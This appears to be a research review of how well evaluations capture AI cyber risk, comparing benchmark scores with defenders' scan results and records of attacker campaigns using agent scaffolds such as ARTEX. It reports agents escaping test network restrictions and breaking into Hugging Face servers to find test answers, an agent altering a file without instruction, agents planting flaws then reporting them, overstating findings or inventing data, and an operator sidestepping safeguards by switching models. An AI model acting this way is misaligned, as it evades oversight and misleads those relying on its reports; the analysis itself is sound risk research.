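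Scores on FrontierCyber are much lower than those on older tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates low, even though it reports the rate for the best-performing scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's short-task suite at least once, but it left most of the Medium and Hard FrontierCyber challenges unsolved and solved none of the Elite ones, though it did find and exploit several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone who knew only the short-task score would have overestimated how often the model can break into a given real system.

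### Ability as one part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that even an accurate measure of ability is not enough to assess risk, because an assessor also has to estimate how often attackers will use the ability and how much damage they will do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, reaches more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new and whether the tool enables attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

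Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models could write convincing messages by 2023, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing that year. They suggest that writing the messages was probably not what held criminals back. In their own experiment, three models of the time agreed to at least 90% of 100 disguised requests for help with hacking and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. They still considered the risk moderate, because the models mostly sped up work that attackers could already do.

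They also named developments that would change this judgement, and some have since happened. One was a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training. In Heldt and colleagues' tests of attacks on nonpublic flaws, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.59, almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at 0.60, and users can often remove the refusal training of such models. Another was the free release of tools that automate attacks, so that users would not have to build a scaffold. One such tool, the Stanford group's ARTEMIS, is now public. The moderate rating applied to chat assistants in early 2025, so it cannot be relied on for autonomous agents in 2026.

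Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Events in 2026 have strengthened this objection. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test with reduced safeguards exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around network restrictions. Heldt and colleagues recount that the agents then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. An assessment that begins with an attacker's motives would have missed this route to harm because no criminal had decided to use the agents, while a test of ability could at least have shown that they were capable of it.

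A model's ability is distinct from the risk it poses. To assess both, Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that evaluators work more closely with the companies that see real attacks, and compare each model with the tools attackers already have.

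## What defenders and security researchers found after release

Many organisations tried Claude Mythos Preview on their own systems after April 2026, and several published what they found. Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, rather than giving it an ordinary public release. The aim was to let them repair important software before similar models became widely available.

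AISI's testers mainly wanted to know whether the model could take over a simulated network, whereas most of the partners gave it their own source code and asked it to find flaws. The partners also knew the code well and could check the model's answers. Their reports therefore concern an ability that a cyber range barely measures, so the gap, G, can't be calculated by subtracting a range score from their results.

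### How Cloudflare searched its code

Cloudflare ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare's account of the work, reports that simply asking a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository worked badly. The agent reported some vulnerabilities but examined very little of the code. Such an agent pursues one idea at a time and may lose earlier findings when its scaffold condenses the session history. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could try.

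Its engineers built an eight-stage scaffold instead. First, an agent reads the repository, describes its structure and writes narrow tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with one part of the code. About fifty agents then search at once, and each can compile and run test programs. A separate agent, which cannot report findings of its own, rereads the code and tries to disprove every finding. The next stages send thinly covered areas back for another search, merge duplicate findings and check whether an outsider's input could reach each flaw. If it could, the scaffold creates new search tasks in the repositories that use the faulty code. The last stage writes the report.

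Cloudflare did not publish counts comparing the single agent with the scaffold, so its account is weaker evidence of how much the scaffold helped than the controlled scaffold comparisons are. Mythos Preview could combine bugs into a working attack. When Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same scaffold, they found a fair number of the same bugs but usually stopped before that step.

The partners' version of the model lacked the extra safeguards of public models, but it still refused some requests, and did so inconsistently. It declined to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment that left the code the same. An evaluator who tried only once might have recorded that refusal as a failure.

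A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reported that one run of an early, simpler version of the scaffold found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and tended to find the easier ones. The full scaffold had by then produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which 12,057 (58%) survived validation. Cloudflare added findings from another system, bringing the total to 13,841, then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 that were minor or belonged to the wrong repository, leaving 7,245 for its engineers.

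Cloudflare treats models as interchangeable and does not divide these totals among them, so it is unknown how many of the 7,245 findings came from Mythos Preview. It says each additional search pass costs about half as much as the first, but does not give the actual amounts or report how many findings its engineers later rejected. Some candidates were worthless because the agent had edited the source code to make its exploit work, then reported the flaw it had just created. Cloudflare now requires a test that succeeds on the original code. It makes no claim about how many bugs the scaffold misses, because there is no complete list of bugs to check against and repeated runs keep finding new ones.

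### Firefox

Before Mozilla received Mythos Preview, its engineers had already built a scaffold on top of their existing automated testing system and tried it with Claude Opus 4.6, so they only had to swap the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the new model identified 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years.

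The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 bugs with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version, a twelvefold increase. But those 22 apparently came from Anthropic's own work, before Mozilla had built its scaffold. Mozilla credits its results to better models and to much better techniques for using them, so the increase reflects both.

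Mozilla's monthly totals allow a slightly closer comparison. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These included the 271 found with Mythos Preview, 41 reported by outside researchers, and another 111 that Mozilla found itself. About a third of the 111 came from running the same scaffold with Mythos Preview, and another third from running it with other models. That makes roughly 308 bugs found with Mythos Preview and 37 with the other models. The difference is large, but one can't tell how much of it is due to the model without knowing how long each model ran.

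Mozilla generally does not build exploits to test whether attackers could use a bug. It rates a bug as high when the program fails in a way that could be exploitable with enough effort, and one such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The figure of 180 therefore does not measure how many ways there are to break into the browser. Mozilla also describes some failed attempts, which few of the other accounts do. It found in its logs many attempts to escape the browser's protections by a route that an earlier design change had closed. It does not report the effort's cost or false alarm rate, though over 100 people contributed code.

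### Palo Alto Networks and XBOW

Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company published 26 CVEs in May, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. CVEs are numbered public records of known vulnerabilities, and each can cover several related problems. The 26 CVEs covered 75 issues. The number of CVEs rose at least fivefold, while Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a more than sevenfold increase in vulnerabilities.

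The comparison is between a first full scan of over 130 products and an ordinary month. The scan collected flaws that had built up over years, so a second one would probably find fewer even if the model were just as good. Mythos Preview also wasn't the only source of the findings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Palo Alto Networks was also testing Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the company attributes most, but not all, of the findings to AI. A critic, flyingpenguin, argues that the company's own advisory feed contradicts the guide in at least three ways. The counts also don't include cost, staff time or how many suspected flaws turned out to be false.

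Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner of Project Glasswing, estimated in May that organisations had three to five months before attackers broadly gained such abilities. The company profits if customers take that warning seriously, and in August its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) advertised a service built on Mythos 5.

XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It had agents attack running copies of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities, with a limit of 80 actions each. An attack counted as a success only if the agent proved that it could exploit the flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. These reductions are relative, so a 42% reduction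 means that if Opus 4.6 missed 30 vulnerabilities in 100, Mythos Preview would miss about 17.

Because other people had already discovered these flaws, a newer model's training data may have included more of them. The result also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and when XBOW compared models at equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best. Another model, given more time, could find more flaws for less money. This finding runs against the excitement about Mythos Preview, but it also suits XBOW's commercial interests, since its product switches between models.

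XBOW also found that removing access to the running website hurt performance more than withholding the source code, even though every flaw in the set was visible in the code. Ziegler presents this as an argument for XBOW's own service. If the finding holds more widely, it also matters for attackers, who can usually reach a company's website but not its private code.

### curl

The most modest result came from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The model examined about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that his team accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives and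 one was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than those tools, and called the publicity mainly marketing. He acknowledged that it might do better on other code.

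One scan by one person is a small sample of what a model can do, and curl had more vulnerabilities to find. By late May, the project had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The Mythos finding was presumably one of them, and most of the others were probably in code the model had scanned. Stenberg does not list which tools their reporters used, so they might have had a better model or scaffold, or searched more patiently.

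In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The 11% confirmation rate can't be compared with the one in five from May, because the maintainers had by then raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability and Anthropic had apparently not disclosed which model it used. By that point in 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities.

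### Counts without a denominator

| Source | Result | What the result leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 7,245 findings for engineers | Share from Mythos Preview, total cost, human hours, later rejections |
| Mozilla | 271 Firefox bugs | Cost, running time, false alarms, how many an attacker could use |
| Palo Alto Networks | 26 CVEs covering 75 issues | Share from each model, cost, human hours, false alarms |
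| Ziegler | 42% fewer misses than Opus 4.6 | Performance on flaws nobody had found before |
| Stenberg | 1 low-severity flaw from 5 reports | Cost, effort put into the scan, results of repeated scans |

A confirmed flaw proves that the discovery was possible. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed searches and, for a scan of real code, the number of flaws present. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox had, so the 271 bugs found could be most of those remaining in the browser or a small fraction.

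The false-alarm rates at Cloudflare and curl aren't comparable either, because another agent decided which of Cloudflare's candidates to keep, while curl's maintainers made that decision themselves after hours of work. Maintainers have their own standards, and Stenberg writes that he can't help taking criticism of curl personally.

Published findings are also a biased sample. A security vendor whose scan finds nothing has little to advertise, and a company with unrepaired flaws has good reason to keep quiet about them. Stenberg published a disappointing result, but he had no product to sell and many readers who wanted his opinion. Twenty impressive reports could come from twenty users or from two thousand, so they don't show how often users succeed.

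### Repeating the discoveries with smaller models

Some researchers asked whether the discoveries had required Mythos Preview. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, whose AI tools had already examined curl, tested eight small, cheap open-weight models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that these models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort, whose company sells the systems built around such models, concludes that the advantage lies in those systems rather than in the model.

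AISLE's test left out most of the search for the vulnerability. AISLE acknowledges, in a passage quoted in a forum thread started by evelinag (2026), that it gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint about what to consider. Mythos Preview had found that function among all the others. One commenter replied that, as he understood AISLE's argument, a good scaffold supplies such hints itself. Cloudflare's scaffold does something like this by specifying where each searching agent should look and what it should look for.

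But a scaffold also has to send its agents to code with no vulnerabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a vulnerability. If a small model flags all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about 2% of its roughly 510 alarms are real. This is why recognising a flaw in a function known to be faulty is much easier than finding one in a whole program. A scaffold can filter out false alarms by requiring a working exploit, but Cloudflare found that other models were weakest at producing one.

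Aspen Digital describes a replication with stronger models, in which Niels Provos, a security researcher, ran the commercially available Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold and replicated findings of the kind credited to Mythos. Anyone who repeats a published discovery has an advantage over the discoverer because they know there is something to find. If the replication holds up, it is still evidence that the older models had abilities their users had not yet drawn out. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports similar advice that companies without Mythos can run cheaper models on their code and expect plenty of findings.

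### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, resolves part of the disagreement by separating two skills, finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for a known one.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The estimate is not fully independent of the vendors' reports, because many of the scores come from developers, who chose their own scaffolds and numbers of attempts, and one of the benchmarks is XBOW's. But it agrees with what Cloudflare saw when it ran several models in one scaffold.

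Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted published vulnerabilities at 21 organisations instead. Those rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But spending also rose, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for its models. If a company spends ten times as much on searching and finds five times as many flaws, its monthly count looks like a breakthrough even though each dollar finds half as many.

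Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain and may consist mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The evidence from Cloudflare and XBOW fits that conclusion. One scan of curl can't establish Epoch AI's further inference that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there, and the eleven or so other vulnerabilities awaiting publication in late May make the inference doubtful. Epoch AI also counts four false positives, where Stenberg counted three false positives and one ordinary bug.

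### Hacktron's Chrome exploits

The security company Hacktron gave an unusually full account of the effort behind a single exploit. In the spring of 2026, its chief technology officer, Mohan Pedhapati, used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the copy of Chrome's engine built into the chat program Discord. That copy was nine major versions out of date. According to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, the exploit took about a week, 1,765 requests, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283, plus roughly 20 hours of Pedhapati's guidance. He used 23 times the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for an attempt on "The Last Ones", and AISI's agents had no expert to help them.

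Three months later, Pedhapati tried again with newer models. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, in its "Ultra" setting, wrote an entire exploit for a recent version of Chrome with only limited nudging. Users had again discovered what a model could do after its release. But the model, the target and the amount of human help had all changed since the spring, so the improvement doesn't show how much a better scaffold adds. Hacktron has since become a partner of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol.

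The model alone can make an enormous difference. MindFort, another security vendor, cites results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits across its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, produced two. If a user fails with Opus 4.8 and succeeds with Opus 5, the new model is the most likely explanation, even if the user also improved the scaffold.

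SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5's safeguards block exploit writing, and that Anthropic's applications automatically pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Members of a verification programme can get a version with looser limits. Someone who asks for an exploit in the ordinary application and gets a poor one may therefore think Opus 5 wrote it, when it came from Opus 4.8.

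## What attackers' own records show

Vendors and researchers choose which of their results to publish, but attackers leave records they never meant anyone to read, either with the developer of the model they use or on their own badly secured servers. Those records include failures, which most published success stories leave out.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The scaffold split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several agents at once. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government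 agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation and using stolen login details. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database and a person five to twenty minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, people contributed 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples. The overall estimate leaves people 10% to 20% of the work, so it must include other tasks or measure something other than time.

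The agent often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported having login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its findings, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders could doubt this account because the report names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other investigators could look for in their own logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since its report advises security teams to use AI for defence. But the company gained little by admitting that spies had used its product, and it also reported the invented data, which weakens the most dramatic reading of the case.

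The report gives the number of targets, which is rare. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10% to 17% of them. This isn't a value for F, the success rate needed for the gap. Nobody outside the group knows how many attempts it made on each target, and Anthropic identifies the model only as "Claude", a name that covers many models. Anthropic could also see only the group's work with Claude.

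### ARTEX and its copies

ARTEX, the scaffold at the centre of the attacks reported in the autumn of 2026, is an open-source penetration testing tool that anyone could download. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents plans and carries out the work. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August at the latest. ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to closed models such as Claude and GPT, as well as to cheaper Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

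On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean banks, about seven weeks after the attacker's files were exposed online, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). The next day the developer withdrew the code, saying it was meant only for authorised testing. Others already had copies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that modified versions and a commercial edition remain in circulation.

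### Three campaigns from the operators' databases

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live ARTEX consoles and found ten whose operators had left their full databases open. These databases recorded the operators' instructions, their choice of models and the steps the agents took. The table combines figures from two reports on Check Point's study, IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

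| Campaign | Targets | Duration | Tokens | Found or taken | Usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives | 4 days | 167.5 million | 230 findings | No money |
| iPhone signing certificates | 10 services | About two weeks | About 36 billion | Over 300 certificates | 3 certificates |
| Game accounts | 13 websites | About 5 days | – | Over 190,000 records | About 6,000 (estimate) |

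In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced 400,791 messages. They found exposed databases and flaws that let them run commands on other people's servers, but they stole no money. Several times they told the operator that a theft had succeeded because a server had returned the word "success", but the operator's wallet showed no transactions.

ARTEX may have contributed to those false reports. A scaffold could check the wallet before accepting a claim of theft, just as Cloudflare's scaffold requires a test that succeeds on the original code. The check would not have produced any money, but the agents might have kept trying instead of stopping when they believed they had finished.

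The same campaign included a serious intrusion. One agent came across login details for cloud storage that held the iPhone apps of a cryptocurrency service. Without being told to, it altered a file there and confirmed that the change had worked. An attacker could use such access to send malicious software to the service's customers. The owners later restored the file. Check Point found no sign that the operator had profited, so judging the campaign only by its income would miss this intrusion.

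IT-Online reports that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. But according to Spider's Web, when the first attempts brought in nothing, the operator allowed the agents to look for new victims on their own. IT-Online's claim therefore probably means that the operator gave no further prompts within each objective, though a person still changed the campaign's overall direction.

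The certificate campaign ran from 14 to 29 October on two ARTEX consoles. It targeted grey-market services that sign iPhone apps. The operator wanted to resell signing certificates, the digital credentials that make an iPhone accept an app as the work of an approved developer. The operator mostly asked how the work was going and which target was closest to being breached. The agents took more than 300 certificates with their passwords, but only three passed every check for problems such as expiry or cancellation by Apple.

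Check Point puts the model cost at $700 to $1,500, using DeepSeek's list prices. That is $2 to $5 for each certificate taken, but $233 to $500 for each usable one, so the campaign's cost per success differs by a factor of about 100 depending on whether unusable certificates count as successes. Both figures leave out the servers and the operator's time, and Spider's Web reports that the agents also used Kimi, whose prices may differ.

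The agents in the third campaign collected login data for the mobile game *Honor of Kings* from sites that trade game accounts. Some servers kept this data in ordinary files that anyone on the internet could open, so collecting it took more patience than skill. About 3.3% of a sample of the records still gave access to accounts, which suggests that around 6,000 of the 190,000 records worked.

### Comparing the budgets

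The certificate campaign used an average of 3.6 billion tokens per target, 36 times the 100 million that AISI allows for one attempt on "The Last Ones". The two counts differ in several ways, so it is doubtful that a criminal with an ordinary budget searched far more thoroughly than a government institute.

AISI's token limit applies to a single attempt, while the criminal's token total covers everything the agents did against a target in two weeks. AISI's ten attempts on the range with Mythos Preview could use up to 1 billion tokens in total. The campaign used at least 3.6 times that many per target.

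The count may also include the same text many times, because an agent's model receives the record of earlier work again at each step. Suppose the scaffold keeps this record at about 100,000 tokens, and the agent takes 1,000 steps, each adding 1,000 new tokens. The agent has handled 1 million tokens of new text, but a service that counts all input will report more than 100 million. Services often charge much less for input they have stored from the previous step. Check Point's cost estimate works out at only two to four cents per million tokens, so reused input probably makes up much of the 36 billion.

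A full run on "The Last Ones" cost AISI $85, or 85 cents per million tokens. The criminal used weaker models, whose tokens cost between a twentieth and a fortieth as much. The campaign therefore spent $70 to $150 per target, about the price of one or two of AISI's attempts, despite the 36-fold difference in tokens.

The cryptocurrency campaign used far fewer tokens per objective. Its 167.5 million tokens, spread over 292 objectives, come to about 570,000 each, less than a quarter of the 2.5 million that AISI allows per task in its time-horizon tests. The agents may have given up on some objectives that they would have achieved with more tokens. But the token count looks odd, because it averages only 418 per message. Either many of the messages were very short or the database left out reused input. If it left out reused input, dividing one campaign's tokens by the other's would be meaningless.

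Some attackers don't pay for their tokens. Moses (2026), Amazon's chief information security officer, reports that the company's decoy systems captured the working memory of ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes one of the operations that Amazon uncovered. Its agents stole credentials for AI services, and the operators used those credentials to run more agents that looked for others to steal. For such a group, a model's list price is a poor guide to how long the group can continue a search. An analyst comparing the group's results with an evaluator's at a stated cost would have to price the stolen tokens as if the group had bought them.

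### Intrusions at banks and cloud customers

Other investigators confirmed damage by working from the victims' side or from attackers' files. The FBI says attackers using ARTEX stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) counts at least nine banks that disclosed attacks or that local media named as targets, but CrowdStrike has not confirmed the total.

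The attacker got into one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and into another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. The FBI warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems like these. A cyber range that starts the agent inside the company network, as "The Last Ones" does, does not test whether the agent can get in.

The files from this campaign show how hard it is to credit a break-in to one model. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX was the attacker's main tool for finding flaws and breaking into services. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, in some sessions with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in place of Anthropic's models. Headlines named Claude, and the attacker did ask it where to sell Korean data, but an evaluator could not use this case as a field result for Claude.

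The largest numbers come from an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT services company. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and says the group used ARTEX. The FBI says the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate Microsoft cloud environments). Microsoft says only that the group tried to sign in to that many, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300 of them.

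Those 300 successes are weak evidence of any model's skill. The attackers held stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's own applications, and nobody has established how they got them. They moved through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked to Huntress like a script working through a list, and an ordinary program could do that. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the group used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise itself, but it is still uncertain what part the agents played in the decisive step of obtaining the credentials.

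The attackers failed to guess a single password in more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Almost 98% of those attempts were on locked accounts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes a sentence in which Microsoft gives both the 2,250 tenants and a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. According to the detailed figures, that rate was the peak of the failed guessing, while the sign-ins with stolen credentials ran at just over 50 per minute in the burst that Microsoft described.

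Microsoft also reports more convincing successes. Most of the group's targeting failed, but it gained lasting, high-level access at many organisations, in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. That leaves little time to respond, even for a defender who reads every security alert. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and its alert lists cases in which security software blocked attempts to reach a network's central servers. The agents therefore met defences that AISI's range tests leave out, and got past some of them.

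### The share of human work

The records all show that agents can work for days with little supervision, but who carried out the steps that mattered varies between them. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined a Chinese-speaking operator who used DeepSeek in another scaffold. The agent searched for targets and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from the operator's manual exploitation. Counting autonomous actions would have wrongly attributed most of that damage to the agent.

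Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Gambit, which recovered files from an attacker's servers. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached data including tax records and patient files. A commercial AI service carried out the exploitation throughout.

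Target difficulty may explain part of the difference. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes Moses on an attacker who used commercial AI to break into 600 firewalls and moved on to easier targets when defences were stronger. An attacker's total therefore includes many targets chosen because they were weak, while the evaluator's success rate includes every failure on a fixed target.

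Even complete logs don't yield a success rate comparable to a test score. The 230 findings from 292 cryptocurrency objectives don't amount to a 79% success rate, because one target can produce several findings and a finding may be only an agent's claim. To compare the campaign with an evaluation, an analyst would have to know which targets had a usable weakness, how hard each was to exploit and how many separate attempts the agents made. The logs do record the campaign's cost, duration and amount of human involvement, which a cyber range can't supply because the evaluator sets them in advance.

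### Inexpensive models and the open-weight lag

Most of the ten operators whose databases Check Point read used models well below the best available. DeepSeek's Flash family appeared most often, and only three installations included American models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model whose safeguards Check Point saw intervene. The operator using it switched to Chinese models in response and continued the operation, so the record contains little evidence of what Opus 5.5 could have done.

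AISI's July 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones is for the leading open-weight models. The Flash models are a cheaper line, so these operators were probably further behind than the estimate implies. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, the best models' horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 4.7), or about 2.4, in six months. If the best model could reliably complete two-hour tasks, a model six months behind would manage tasks of about 50 minutes.

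The disadvantage of using a weaker model varies with the task. A stronger model would have added little to the game-account campaign, because opening a file that a server offers to everyone doesn't require the best model. GLM-5.3, which the South Korean attacker had access to, performed almost as well as Claude Opus 5 when Heldt and colleagues tested attacks on nonpublic flaws. A stronger model might have mattered more in the cryptocurrency campaign, where the agents had to understand unfamiliar payment systems after breaking in. The Mexican campaign ended about two months before AISI tested Mythos Preview, so it is not evidence about the strongest current models either.

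## How much use of deployed models goes unseen

The ten ARTEX operators whose databases Check Point read had carelessly left them open, so they may not be typical of the rest. Many attackers use other scaffolds. Researchers have four main ways to observe how people use released models in attacks: internet scans, model providers' logs, decoy systems called honeypots, and forensic work after an intrusion. Each method counts something different and misses some users completely.

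### Counting consoles by internet scan

A scanning company sends connection requests to addresses across the internet and records the replies. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one such service, which dates from 2015. Researchers can search the records for features that identify a program. ARTEX is easy to identify, according to *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026), because its operators host the web console themselves and every version comes with the same favicon, the small picture in a browser tab. The count misses operators who change the favicon or keep the console behind a firewall. ARTEX doesn't need a public console, so Censys thinks the true total is probably higher, TechRadar reports.

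Published counts of this tool differ by a factor of ten. In the table, Check Point's figures come from IT-Online, and Censys's figures come from Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

| Count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point, past or present hosts | To early November 2026 | 2,557 |
| Check Point, live public hosts | Early November | 1,608 |
| Censys, hosts with a public console | Early November | 1,465 |
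| Censys, distinct-looking deployments | Early November | About 815 |
| The Hacker News, all addresses seen | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| The Hacker News, addresses online | Final week of that period | About 4,200 |

Censys arrived at 815 by excluding two blocks of identically configured hosts, about 650 in total. One operator may run a whole block, or a hosting company may rent ready-made consoles to hundreds of customers. A scan can't distinguish these cases, so 815 may be no closer than 1,465 to the number of operators.

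The total of 8,427 addresses is high partly because it is cumulative and counts a console again each time it moves. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, so an operator who moved that often after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October would account for about six addresses. The true median may be longer, because a console that first appeared on 20 November could be observed for only four days before the data ended.

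Double counting does not explain the growth. In August, fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week. After the withdrawal, 900 to 1,300 appeared each week, and 7,596 of the 8,427 addresses date from that period. The withdrawal may not have caused the increase, since it came one day after CrowdStrike's report made ARTEX famous.

The crawl behind the December figure also seems to have found more addresses than Check Point did. It had found 831 before the withdrawal. At 900 more a week, it would have reached about 4,400 by 5 November, when Check Point's total was around 2,557. A scanner that visits less often misses many consoles that last only a few days, which may explain part of the difference.

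The FBI alert of 13 November mentions more than 1,600 exposed consoles, but it doesn't independently confirm that count, because Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* points out that the alert only summarises 11 earlier reports. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) relays a claim that the figure came from Censys, although the figure is closer to Check Point's 1,608 than to Censys's 1,465.

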